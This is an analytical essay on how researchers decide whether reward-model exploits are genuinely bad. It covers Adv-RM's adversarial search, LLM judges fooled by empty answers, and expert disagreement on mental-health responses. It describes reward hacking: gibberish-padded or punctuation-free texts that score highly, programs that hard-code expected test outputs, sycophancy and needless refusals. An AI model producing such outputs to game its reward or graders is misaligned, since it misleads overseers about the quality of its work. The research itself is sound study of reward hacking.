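People often treat "this response is bad" and "the reward model ranks this response above a better one" as the same claim. If q is quality by whatever standard the researcher has chosen, the first claim about response A is

q(A) < t,

where t is the lowest acceptable quality. The second is the test that Bukharin and colleagues wrote for a pair of responses, with q in place of the gold reward:

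q(A) < q(B), while r(A) > r(B).

Either claim can be true without the other.

Suppose both necklace answers are accurate and useful, but the short one is slightly better. A reward model that scores the long one higher has ranked them wrongly, though neither answer is bad. Now suppose a language model writes ten answers, all containing the false claim that silver never tarnishes, and the reward model scores the least misleading one highest. That answer is still bad, even though the reward model ranked the ten correctly.

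The difference matters because most preference data consist of comparisons, and every comparison that doesn't end in a tie has a losing response. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, about 80% of individual responses received ratings above the midpoint of the scale, so many responses that lost a comparison were probably quite good. Even a unanimous vote against the long necklace answer wouldn't show that it was bad, since every voter might think it was good and the short one slightly better.

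Comparing two responses can also produce a winner when they are equal on the quality being tested. Tripathi and colleagues gave LLM judges pairs of responses that followed all the formatting rules equally well but differed in a feature such as assertive tone. When the judges scored each response separately, 85% to 93% of pairs received equal scores. When they compared the responses directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairs, although they had been told to judge only the formatting and could choose a tie. In another test, adding such a feature to the losing response changed the verdict in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of separate scorings. The figures for human judges may differ, and separate scoring may miss small but real differences between responses.

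A researcher can test whether a response is bad by comparing it with one that people have already agreed is only just acceptable, such as a plain necklace answer. If informed judges consistently rank the candidate exploit below the plain answer, it is unacceptable by their standard. If the reward model nevertheless scores the candidate higher, it has ranked the pair wrongly. The result depends on where people set the minimum. With its false claim about silver, the long answer might fall below the minimum for someone who thinks gift advice must be accurate, but stay above it for someone who cares more about having a list of things to consider.

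## How have researchers shown that a high-scoring response is bad?

A search for overrated responses can produce thousands of candidate exploits, far more than people have time to read. Most researchers have therefore identified the bad ones by other means, such as a second reward model, an LLM judge, an answer key or a measure built for the task. Where people did check, they confirmed the crudest failures, but the checks were small and few researchers report how often their human judges agreed.

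### How Adv-RM searches for exploits

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, a target to attack and another for comparison. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that the target scores highly and the comparison model scores low. They reason that such a response is probably unlike anything in the training data, and probably bad.

Adv-RM first checks the target's score for a response, r₁, against a threshold T. The threshold is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the same prompt. These come from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which is also the model that the search starts from. The response then earns

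r₁ − λr₂ if r₁ > T, and r₁ − C otherwise,

where r₂ is the comparison model's score, λ is a weight, and C is a constant chosen so that responses below the threshold always earn less than those above it.

Bukharin and colleagues considered rewarding only disagreement between the two models. But the search could then find responses that both models score highly, as long as one scores them much higher than the other. Subtracting a multiple of r₂ steers the search towards responses that the comparison model gives low scores. They rescaled both models' scores to have a standard deviation of 1 and tried weights of 8, 10 and 12.

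Suppose λ is 10 and T is 0. A response with r₁ = 1 and r₂ = −2 earns a reward of 21, while one with r₁ = 3 and r₂ = 1 earns −7. The search favours the first response despite its lower target score, because with λ this large, most of the reward comes from a low r₂. A response can have a low r₂ because it is bad or because the comparison model scores it too low, and the search selects for both kinds.

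A filter then keeps a response only if it exceeds the threshold and its value of r₁ − λr₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If those values are normally distributed, about 2.5% of ordinary responses would have a value that high.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between reward models indicates low quality, using the kind of synthetic experiment that Gao and colleagues introduced. They trained two small reward models on labels from a gold reward model, Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, with the data in a different order for each. Among ordinary responses, disagreement between the small models had almost no correlation with the gold score (−0.05). Among responses from the search, the correlation was −0.70. Extreme disagreement is therefore a useful warning in this setting, but mild disagreement is a poor guide to quality.

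The synthetic setting favours the method because both small models had learned from the gold model's own labels. In real use, the comparison model is another fallible reward model. For example, Llama-Nemotron 70B was the comparison model in attacks on two other reward models, but in a separate attack on Llama-Nemotron itself, it gave high scores to some long texts with gibberish in the middle.

Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response if both reward models overrate it. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, believe this happens with flattery. They used Adv-RM to protect a model during training, then tested whether the model kept to correct answers when a user disagreed. Its sycophancy rate was 47.6%, compared with 36.4% under their own method. They attribute this to biases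 the two reward models share from training on the same data, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

### Two tests of success

Bukharin and colleagues count an attack as successful if it reverses a preference, so that the target scores the adversarial response above an ordinary one that is better by the gold reward. Two similar responses can pass this test by chance, so the synthetic experiments also use a stricter one:

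z(r₁) > 0 and z(r_gold) < −1.96,

where z is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the average for ordinary responses. The response must beat the average by the target's score and be close to the bottom by the gold score. Bukharin and colleagues describe this as the bottom 5%, although −1.96 cuts off only the bottom 2.5% of a normal distribution.

An attack's success rate can depend on the test used. An older attack that replaces words with synonyms reversed the preference for 18.8% of test prompts but never passed the stricter test. Its responses were sometimes worse than the originals, but never near the bottom in quality. Adv-RM passed both tests on every test prompt.

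On the training prompts, Adv-RM passed the stricter test 92.9% of the time. The rate fell to 73.3% without the filter, 16.4% with equal weights on the two reward models, and zero without the threshold. So in the synthetic setting, most of the success depended on weighting the comparison model's low score heavily.

The stricter test comes closer to showing that a response is bad rather than just worse than another. But its minimum score is still relative, because it depends on what one small model usually writes. The test also requires gold scores for many ordinary responses, so Bukharin and colleagues used it only with a gold reward model. Their human and LLM judges applied only the preference-reversal test.

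### What people and LLM judges decided

Bukharin and colleagues attacked three reward models that had performed well on a public benchmark. Four people judged about 50 pairs of responses for each method without knowing which method had produced which response. They could rate one response as better or both as similar in quality.

Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, also judged pairs of responses to 128 prompts. Each model compared every pair in both orders, and its preference counted only if it chose the same response both times. The table shows how often each judge confirmed a preference reversal. The over-optimised responses come from deliberate over-training against the target.

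| Target | Source of the responses | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | Adv-RM | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Skywork 27B | Over-optimisation | 20% | 32% | 14% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Adv-RM | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | Over-optimisation | 24% | 7% | 3% |
| Nemotron 340B | Adv-RM | 79% | 76% | 82% |
| Nemotron 340B | Over-optimisation | 18% | 23% | 19% |

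All three judges confirmed nearly every attack on Skywork. For Llama-Nemotron 70B, whether most of the attacks succeeded depends on the judge. The 12-point gap between people and DeepSeek-R1 could be due to chance, but the 59-point gap between people and Llama 405B is far too large for that.

Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses may fool LLM judges too. This is plausible, since a person would easily notice a patch of gibberish in a long text. Llama 405B and Llama-Nemotron 70B both derive from Meta's Llama models and may share weaknesses, though the experiment didn't test this. The rule about order could also have lowered the figure, because a judge that always chose whichever response came first would confirm no attacks, even if the adversarial responses were bad. The published figures don't separate inconsistent verdicts from verdicts in favour of the adversarial response.

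The human figures depend on few verdicts. The 83% matches 44 successes in 53 pairs, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The standard errors suggest one verdict per pair, but Bukharin and colleagues don't explain how they combined the four people's judgments. They also report no agreement rate, so readers can't tell how often the four disagreed.

The low rates for over-optimised responses are consistent with the researchers' impression that many had only minor quirks. A rate of about 20% isn't evidence that the responses were worse, because 25% would have counted as successes if people had called half of the pairs similar and split evenly on the rest.

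### Training pairs that nobody reviewed

Bukharin and colleagues used about 1,000 of the adversarial responses they found as training data. Each preference pair had an ordinary response as "chosen" and an adversarial one as "rejected". No person reviewed the labels. The researchers justify this by the attack's high success rate, which makes most of the labels likely to be right. But if the human results for the three targets also apply here, between zero and about a fifth of the rejected responses might not be clearly worse than an ordinary one.

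With the new pairs, the reward model's benchmark accuracy rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, but optimisation could continue for two to three times as many steps before the language model's responses stopped improving on the original model's. This suggests that the labels were useful as a group. It doesn't confirm that any particular response was an exploit, because training can work even if some labels are wrong.

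### Who decided in other studies

Other groups have identified bad high-scoring responses in several ways. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models with human majorities. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, had GPT-4 look for exploits and checked some of its verdicts against those of two experts. Pathmanathan and Huang's proposed method, REFORM, relies on language models alone. Beigi and colleagues used measures specific to each task. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the test responses contained no answer, so nobody had to judge their quality.

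| Study | Who or what decided | Question | Ties and uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bukharin and colleagues | Four people; separately, two LLM judges | Which response is better? | People could answer "similar quality"; LLM judges had to choose the same response in both orders |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Three people per pair | Which response do you prefer? | People could declare a tie |
| Miao and colleagues | GPT-4, with two experts checking 200 dialogues | Does the response fit a description of an exploit? | GPT-4 could answer "invalid" when unsure; the experts reconsidered cases until they agreed |
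| Pathmanathan and Huang | Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 | How harmful is the response? | No direct comparison, so no ties |
| Beigi and colleagues | Task measures, including GPT-4's verdicts on code | Does the response give in to the user, run too long or cheat on tests? | No option for people, since none judged |
| Zhao and colleagues | A reference answer | Does the response give the correct answer? | None, since the responses were empty of content |

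People often choose the tie option when responses are close. In a separate comparison of ordinary training methods, Miao and colleagues' experts called 29% to 32% of pairs a tie. Without that option, many of their verdicts would have reflected no real preference.

### What a majority of three can show

Bharadwaj and colleagues had people judge 100 pairs for each of the five features they tested, including length and vagueness. On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

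Crowdworkers in the United States and Britain judged the pairs for four of the features. They had to pass a screening test and explain each choice, and they could judge no more than three pairs per feature. Judging the vagueness pairs required knowledge of language research, so three of the paper's authors did it.

After the researchers removed ties and pairs with no majority, agreement ranged from 71.9% for length to 85.7% for vagueness. A unanimous vote counted as 100% and a 2–1 vote as 67%, so no feature could score below 67%, and three people choosing by coin flip would average 75%. These figures therefore aren't directly comparable to the agreement rates of 60% to 80% in ordinary preference data.

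The published rates make it possible to work out how many votes were unanimous:

| Feature | Judges | Pairs with a majority | Unanimous votes | Expected from coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Crowdworkers | 89 | 14 | 22 |
| Flattery | Crowdworkers | 85 | 19 | 21 |
| Jargon | Crowdworkers | 91 | 29 | 23 |
| List structure | Crowdworkers | 95 | 40 | 24 |
| Vagueness | Three authors | 98 | 56 | 25 |

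For length and flattery, unanimous votes were no more common than expected by chance. Counting a pair with two votes for one response and one for a tie as 2–1 would lower the expected numbers slightly, but it wouldn't change the comparison much. Vagueness had by far the most unanimous votes. The judges who rated it were experts, but they had also designed the study and presumably shared an idea of what was wrong with vague answers.

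The votes can still show what people prefer on average. The majority favoured the longer response in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. These gaps are good evidence that the reward models overvalue length and jargon relative to majority preference, but much weaker evidence about any particular long response, because one person's vote often decided a pair.

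For the same reason, the 39.4% isn't an error rate for reward models. If a pair divides people evenly, any reward model will disagree with a majority of three half the time. Ties may also have raised the figure, because Bharadwaj and colleagues' formula counts a tied vote as a disagreement when the reward model favours the response with more of the feature.

Training a reward model to treat a feature as a fault can also make it disagree with people more often. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the rejected response had extra jargon, vagueness or another of the features. Disagreement with people fell sharply for jargon and vagueness, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for list structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Both rises are within the margin of error, but the researchers attribute them to overcorrection, since the original models had favoured lists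 about as often as people did and flattery less often.

### When a language model decides

Miao and colleagues described an exploit to GPT-4 and asked whether a response matched the description, rather than which of two responses was better. A response matched if it contained a lot of irrelevant material, needlessly refused a harmless request or kept repeating the same idea. GPT-4 could answer yes, no or "invalid".

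Two experts in language-model alignment then judged 200 dialogue responses using the same kind of description. When they disagreed, they reconsidered until they reached a consensus. GPT-4 matched the consensus in 195 cases (97.5%).

GPT-4's 97.5% agreement with the experts shows that it usually applied the description as they did. The description could still miss what makes a response bad, as any written rubric could. Miao and colleagues also don't report how often the experts agreed before they reconsidered, or how many of the 200 responses were exploits. If only 10 were, a judge that never flagged an exploit would still have matched the experts 95% of the time.

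The method worked less well for summaries, where Miao and colleagues found exploits hard to describe to GPT-4 in simple instructions. They switched to a detector that flags outliers in a reward model's internal representations. It matched the experts' consensus on 95% of 200 summaries, but the same questions about prior agreement and the number of exploits apply.

Pathmanathan and Huang tried to make responses bad by construction. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a preference dataset and trained a language model on it, so that the model learned to write the kind of response that annotators had rejected. They then steered the model towards responses with high reward-model scores. To check that these responses still belonged to the rejected class, they had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate how harmful they were. They say they used automatic methods because of the cost of labelling,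 and suggest that human annotation could make the results more reliable.

This approach is only as reliable as the original labels. A "rejected" response has only lost a comparison, whereas Pathmanathan and Huang's definition of a failure requires its status to be unambiguous. In one of their published examples, both the chosen and the rejected response help with a harmful request. Their original reward models matched the labels on unaltered test pairs only 63% and 69% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the models' errors, but these rates give little reason to treat every label as unambiguous.

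LLM judges can also miss failures that a person would see immediately. Zhao and colleagues discovered this when a training run collapsed. The language model had begun to write only very short openings with no solution after them, and the LLM judge kept rewarding them. The researchers then gave several judges ten responses without content, along with the question and the correct answer, and asked only whether each response matched that answer.

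On a set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted one of these responses 79.7% of the time. The highest rates for GPT-4o and Claude 4 were 28.9% and 4.1%. The weakness varied widely among these models, which date from 2024 and 2025. Asking a judge to reason step by step or taking the majority of several verdicts didn't reliably help. A researcher who relies on an LLM judge to confirm exploits therefore needs to test it on obvious failures first.

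### Plain failures and stylistic excess

Zhao and colleagues used responses that plainly fail. A response to a mathematics question can't be correct if it contains no answer, so no preference vote is needed to show that it is bad. The researchers did collect human judgments on 500 ordinary responses, but only to check that a judge they had retrained was still accurate. Its agreement with people, measured by kappa, was 0.90.

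Some of the responses Adv-RM found are just as plainly bad. Skywork could give high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, and Llama-Nemotron 70B could give them to long texts with gibberish in the middle. Hardly anyone who meant the prompt seriously would want either. The human check usefully confirms that such responses are worse than ordinary ones, but most readers could tell from a single example.

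Programs can also pass the visible tests by cheating. Beigi and colleagues count a program as cheating if, for example, it contains the expected outputs instead of a method for calculating them. Such a program can't do what the user asked for. GPT-4 identified the cheating programs, so individual verdicts may be wrong, but there is little dispute that cheating is a fault.

Nemotron 340B's weakness is harder to classify. It could give high scores to responses without punctuation, which are tiresome to read but may still contain a correct and useful answer. People preferred the ordinary response in 79% of pairs from this attack. This supports the claim that the unpunctuated responses are worse, but it doesn't show that they are unacceptable, because nobody asked the judges that question.

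Miao and colleagues' examples range from plain failures to excesses that some people would tolerate. One summary copies much of the original post, which defeats the purpose of a summary. An answer about Christmas traditions gives relevant examples, then adds paragraph after paragraph of good wishes. Another response refuses to recommend a poison, then gives mental health advice. Miao and colleagues classify this last response as an exploit because it is wordy and drifts from the request, but someone who cares most about safety might consider it good.

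Longer responses are the clearest example of how a supposed exploit can be an improvement. Beigi and colleagues measured the length of summaries and their overlap with reference summaries. In one model, ordinary RLHF increased the average length from 142 to 341 tokens, but it also raised the overlap score from 22.8 to 24.1, and GPT-4o preferred the RLHF model's responses to the original model's 56.2% of the time. Their own method achieved a higher overlap score, 25.0, with an average of only 157 tokens. This suggests that most of the extra length was unnecessary, but not that the longer summaries were worse than the original model's.

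A feature can raise a reward model's score without being a fault. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose features that might explain why one response outscored another. They tested each feature by adding it to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the scores moved as predicted both times, they had good evidence that the reward model was responding to the feature. To find biases, however, they also had to judge which features "appear unrelated to substantive response quality", and changes in the reward model's score can't settle that judgment.

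Researchers can sometimes avoid disputes about style by testing its effect on questions with known answers, as Fein and colleagues did with wordy answers to mathematics problems. They also tested confidence by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers. This reduced the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6%, because the models more often scored an incorrect answer stated without doubt above the correct one. People may disagree about how much doubt an answer should express, but in these cases the higher-scoring answer was wrong according to the answer key.

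## Does a panel of experts settle the matter?

When a question has no answer key, a researcher can ask experts in the subject whether a response is bad. Experts notice errors that crowdworkers miss. They often agree about whether an answer is correct, but much less about what a good response should do. Adding experts makes the average score steadier but doesn't resolve this disagreement.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

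In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts agree when they rate AI responses about mental health, where a bad response can lead to a death. The researchers, most of them at Stanford University, wrote prompts from imaginary users whose problems ranged from ADHD to suicidal thoughts. Four language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, each answered 90 prompts. Three certified psychiatrists (A, B and C) then scored all 360 responses from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written which response. They had a written description of every score and had spent 90 minutes practising together and discussing their differences.

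Agreement was poor on every factor. For a single psychiatrist, the ICC (the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses) ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. A common guideline treats anything below 0.40 as poor.

| Factor | ICC for one psychiatrist | Average score from A | Average score from B | Average score from C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
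| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

The widest gap was in the boundaries and disclaimers category, which covers how clearly a response explains the chatbot's limits and when to seek professional help. C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. A gave 170 responses a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2.

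Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored a response high, the others systematically scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when raters differ only in how strict they are. If one person gives every response a 2, another a 3 and another a 4, alpha is about −0.5, although nobody has ranked any response above another. C's nearly constant scores fit this explanation better, since they suggest a much stricter standard rather than a reversed one.

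The low ICCs for harm also need careful interpretation, because the psychiatrists may have seen most responses as about equally safe, which lowers the ICC even when scores are close. On the published scale, a 5 means no foreseeable harm, and all three psychiatrists' averages were close to 4 or above. Jafari and colleagues seem to have read this scale backwards in one passage. They cite C's high scores as evidence that C saw the most harm, but if C used the published scale, those scores mean that C saw the least.

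Disagreement was greater on some of the most serious problems. Jafari and colleagues measured how far the three scores for each response were from their average. The typical distance was 0.60 points for suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD. For comparison, scores of 3, 4 and 5 have an average distance of 0.67. The researchers describe suicide and self-harm as the most divisive topics, although responses about hallucinations had almost the same figure as those about suicidal thoughts. Seven of the ten most disputed responses concerned suicide or self-harm.

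### Three clinical outlooks

After the scoring, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and was lenient towards responses that avoided harm but offered little help. B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, and so counted a safe reply as a failure if it was cold enough to make someone close the chat. C stressed cultural context and pointed out that a chatbot can't know how isolated users are or whom they can turn to.

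These outlooks help explain the gap in scores on boundaries. C gave a high score only if the response reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues call this a conflict of values and consider both positions defensible.

The scale's unclear wording may also have contributed. The description of a 4 includes a "clear role statement", which favours C's reading. The description of a 2 combines having no disclaimer with overstepping into diagnosis or treatment, so a response that has no disclaimer but doesn't overstep fits neither description well. The researchers could rewrite the scale, but they would first have to decide whether a disclaimer is necessary, which is what A and C disagree about.

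With only three psychiatrists, the study can't show how common these outlooks are. Only one psychiatrist held each outlook, so nobody can separate the effect of C's cultural approach from the effect of C's strictness. The psychiatrists also explained their scores after giving them, and such explanations may not be accurate. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and approaches, which probably lowered agreement. All three had trained in the United States.

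The 95% confidence interval for the overall ICC of 0.269 is narrow, from 0.245 to 0.293. But however many responses three people score, we learn little about how much another three would differ. Jafari and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" and say that other panels need to repeat the study. The result shows that experts can disagree even in a carefully designed evaluation, but not that they usually do.

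### Where professionals agree more

Experts agree more when they judge whether an answer is correct. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged answers from five language models. Pairs of physicians agreed 84% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.61. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians scoring answers to clinical cases agreed 77% of the time on one set and 88% on another.

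Physicians also evaluated responses for HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 benchmark of health conversations, by deciding whether a response met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 such judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, so a pair agreed about 77.5% of the time. However, 77% of verdicts were "met", so two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

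The HealthBench physicians differed little in overall strictness, which accounted for 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. They disagreed about particular responses. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. The evidence is stronger for good responses than for bad ones. Physicians split on 1.9% of cases in the highest-quality group, but on 38.5% in the lowest, which covered all cases with a pass rate below half. Part of this pattern is automatic, because the researchers calculated quality from the same verdicts.

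Some of these splits may come from physicians who would answer differently a second time. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies. For biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality, the pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Psychiatrists also disagree about patients as well as chatbots. In field trials of a standard diagnostic manual, kappa for major depression was 0.28.

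Professionals in other fields don't always agree more than ordinary annotators do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI systems' work with that of human professionals in 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compared pieces of work without being told who or what had produced them, and spent over an hour on each comparison on average. Two experts agreed 71% of the time, about as often as the crowdworkers who compared short summaries for OpenAI.

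The 71% includes partial agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues counted a tie against a win as half an agreement, so two experts choosing at random among "win", "tie" and "loss" would score 56%. The experts considered style, format and relevance as well as correctness. They agreed more about the work of weaker models, which was easier to distinguish from the human work.

### How agreement depends on the criterion

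Comparing professions can mislead because the tasks differ too. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) kept the experts the same and varied the question. Three communication experts judged 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. They used 21 criteria from four sets, applying each set to 50 conversations. Weighted kappa between two experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84.

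The experts generally agreed about behaviour they could see in the text. The median kappa was 0.77 for how much practical advice the supporter gave and 0.76 for whether the supporter tried to explore the other person's experiences. It was only 0.29 for whether a reply communicated an understanding of those experiences. Kumar and colleagues suggest that experts have to guess more when a criterion concerns intentions or feelings. Fluency doesn't fit this pattern. Its kappa was 0.11, perhaps because most replies were easy to understand, which would leave little variation to agree about.

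All three experts were authors of the paper, and one had trained with another, so they may have shared more assumptions than independent experts would. But they had only a brief introduction to the criteria, and Kumar and colleagues think more training would have raised agreement.

A researcher could therefore get firmer verdicts on a candidate exploit by asking about visible features. Experts would probably agree on whether a reply to someone with suicidal thoughts gives the number of a crisis line. But agreeing that the number is missing doesn't mean the reply is bad. A and C might agree that a response contains no disclaimer and still disagree about whether it needs one.

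### What averaging does

Researchers often deal with disagreement by averaging the experts' scores. Suppose each score is the sum of a part that experts in general share and a part peculiar to one expert. If the total variance is 1, the shared part has variance r, which is the reliability of a single expert, and the individual part has variance 1 − r. Averaging k independent experts leaves the shared part unchanged but reduces the variance of the individual part to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is therefore

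R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. If r is 0.25, three experts give 0.75/1.5 = 0.50, and ten give 2.5/3.25 = 0.77.

| Reliability of one expert | Average of 3 | Average of 10 | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 (psychiatrists on boundaries) | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The psychiatrists' overall ICC rises from 0.269 to 0.525 when the researchers average all three psychiatrists' scores, just as the formula predicts. If the formula holds for larger panels, the average score for boundaries would need about 32 psychiatrists to reach an ICC of 0.75.

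A reliability of 0.77 means that another ten experts, chosen in the same way, would produce similar averages. Averaging doesn't make any individual expert more reliable. The averages may also be wrong, because averaging doesn't remove mistakes that experts tend to share. If a researcher recruits all ten experts from one clinic, their average will approach that clinic's view rather than the profession's.

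In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), fifteen counselling experts scored sessions in which one language model played the counsellor and another played the client. On four of the five measures, the reliability of a single expert's scores was between 0.20 and 0.26, while the reliability of the fifteen experts' average scores was between 0.79 and 0.84.

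The reliability figures for the averaged scores assume that all 15 experts scored every session, but only eight to ten scored each one. Kiuchi and colleagues warn that these figures don't directly estimate the reliability of the averages used in their study. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging the scores of nine experts would give a reliability of roughly 0.69 to 0.76.

The remaining measure was how well the counsellor dealt with a client's arguments against changing. Reliability was 0.03 for a single expert and only 0.30 for the experts' average. The experts found that the simulated clients rarely resisted, so the conversations gave little evidence of this skill. Adding experts would make the average more stable, but it wouldn't supply the missing evidence.

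### When nobody agrees with the average

An average can be highly reliable even if no expert would defend it. Suppose that half of all psychiatrists share A's standard for disclaimers and half share C's, and that they score these responses:

- Response X recommends professional help but has no disclaimer. Half of the psychiatrists give it a 4 and half give it a 2.
- Response Y recommends professional help and has a clear disclaimer. Everyone gives it a 4.
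- Response Z impersonates a doctor. Everyone gives it a 1.

A panel of a hundred would produce averages close to 3, 4 and 1, and so would another hundred. But neither half of the panel thinks X deserves a 3, which on Jafari and colleagues' scale means that a response has a partial disclaimer and is mildly over-directive.

If the minimum acceptable score is 3, X passes, although half the psychiatrists consider it inadequate. A majority vote wouldn't solve this problem, because the verdict of a three-person panel would depend on whether the researcher happened to recruit more people like A or like C. Jafari and colleagues describe averaging as a policy choice because it determines which errors an AI system makes and who bears the risk.

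Averages cause less trouble when experts differ only in strictness. If one expert scores three responses 5, 4 and 3 and another scores them 3, 2 and 1, the averages are 4, 3 and 2, which keep the ranking both experts gave. The averages would support a claim that one response is worse than another, but not settle whether either is unacceptable. Strictness alone can't explain the psychiatrists' scores, because C gave the lowest averages for empathy and the highest for both harm factors.

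Choosing experts as the judges also means choosing a standard of quality. For six of Kumar and colleagues' criteria, the people who received the support also rated it, and their ratings agreed more with crowdworkers' ratings (median kappa 0.33) than with experts' (0.11). Kumar and colleagues caution that recipients and crowdworkers may both have been too generous, which would inflate the agreement between them.

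### What discussion can resolve

Instead of averaging, a panel can try to reach a single verdict, a process called adjudication. Kraus and Kroll describe methods in which annotators discuss every disputed case, follow a rule for ties or leave the decision to an additional person. In the German clinical study, an additional physician's rating resolved 2,537 of 2,770 unresolved answers (91.6%). But a deciding vote only shows which side has more members, not why the annotators disagreed or whether the minority was mistaken.

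Discussion works best when some experts have noticed an error, such as a dangerous dose, that others missed. It can also reveal that experts have interpreted a criterion differently.

Missing information is another problem that researchers can sometimes fix. For part of HealthBench, physicians had separately labelled the kind of uncertainty in each prompt. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the prompt lacked context or was ambiguous, 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty. They may find it easy to agree that a response should admit what medicine doesn't know. However, these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context would probably leave most of it unresolved.

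Some of the psychiatrists' disagreement may have arisen because they pictured different users. B said that when scoring a response, "I might imagine a different person than you do." Describing the user's age, history and support would give them all the same person to imagine. But a chatbot often lacks those details too, so the experts would be judging an easier situation than the one it faced.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that adjudication would have resolved the psychiatrists' disagreements. They argue that the 90-minute practice session had already dealt with misunderstandings, that the interviews revealed different clinical philosophies, and that there may be no correct answer. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." These are good reasons for doubt, but the researchers didn't test adjudication, and they acknowledge that more practice might have reduced some of the disagreements.

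Longer training can raise agreement. Kumar and colleagues cite research in which trained annotators reached an alpha of 0.73 when judging emotional support. Kiuchi and colleagues cite studies of counselling in which raters trained for 39 to 40 hours before scoring sessions, although their agreement on some measures was still only fair. Neither result shows whether training helped people judge quality more accurately or taught them to apply one school's standard.

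Discussion can also create agreement through conformity. Suppose three experts, each with a reliability of 0.25, discuss a response and the two junior members adopt the senior member's score. They now agree completely, but the panel has only one expert's judgment, so its reliability is 0.25 rather than the 0.50 that the Spearman–Brown formula gives for three independent experts. Readers can't tell from the final scores alone whether this has happened. The same uncertainty applies to the exploits confirmed for Miao and colleagues by two experts, who reconsidered disputed cases until they agreed.

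To check for conformity, a researcher can record each expert's score and reasons before the discussion, then ask for a private score afterwards. A better check is to have two panels discuss the same responses separately. If both panels reject a response because they found the same dangerous dose, they have probably found a real error. If one panel decides that every response needs a disclaimer and the other decides that a referral is enough, each has reached a consensus, but the disagreement between A and C remains, now between the panels.

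## Do written rubrics settle the matter?

A rubric replaces the question of whether a response is good with narrower questions, on which experts tend to agree more. But people can still disagree about which criteria to choose, how to weight them and how to interpret them. In two recent experiments, rubrics and overall judgments led to very different verdicts on the same kinds of responses.

### How a rubric produces a score

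In training, each prompt usually has its own rubric. Every criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the response should contain and negative for a fault. A verifier, usually a language model, decides whether the response meets each criterion. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these decisions into a score between 0 and 1:

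R = [Σ wₖgₖ (over positive weights) + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) (over negative weights)] / Σ |wₖ|,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the verifier decides that the response meets it and 0 if not. A response therefore earns points for the desired features it has and for the faults it avoids.

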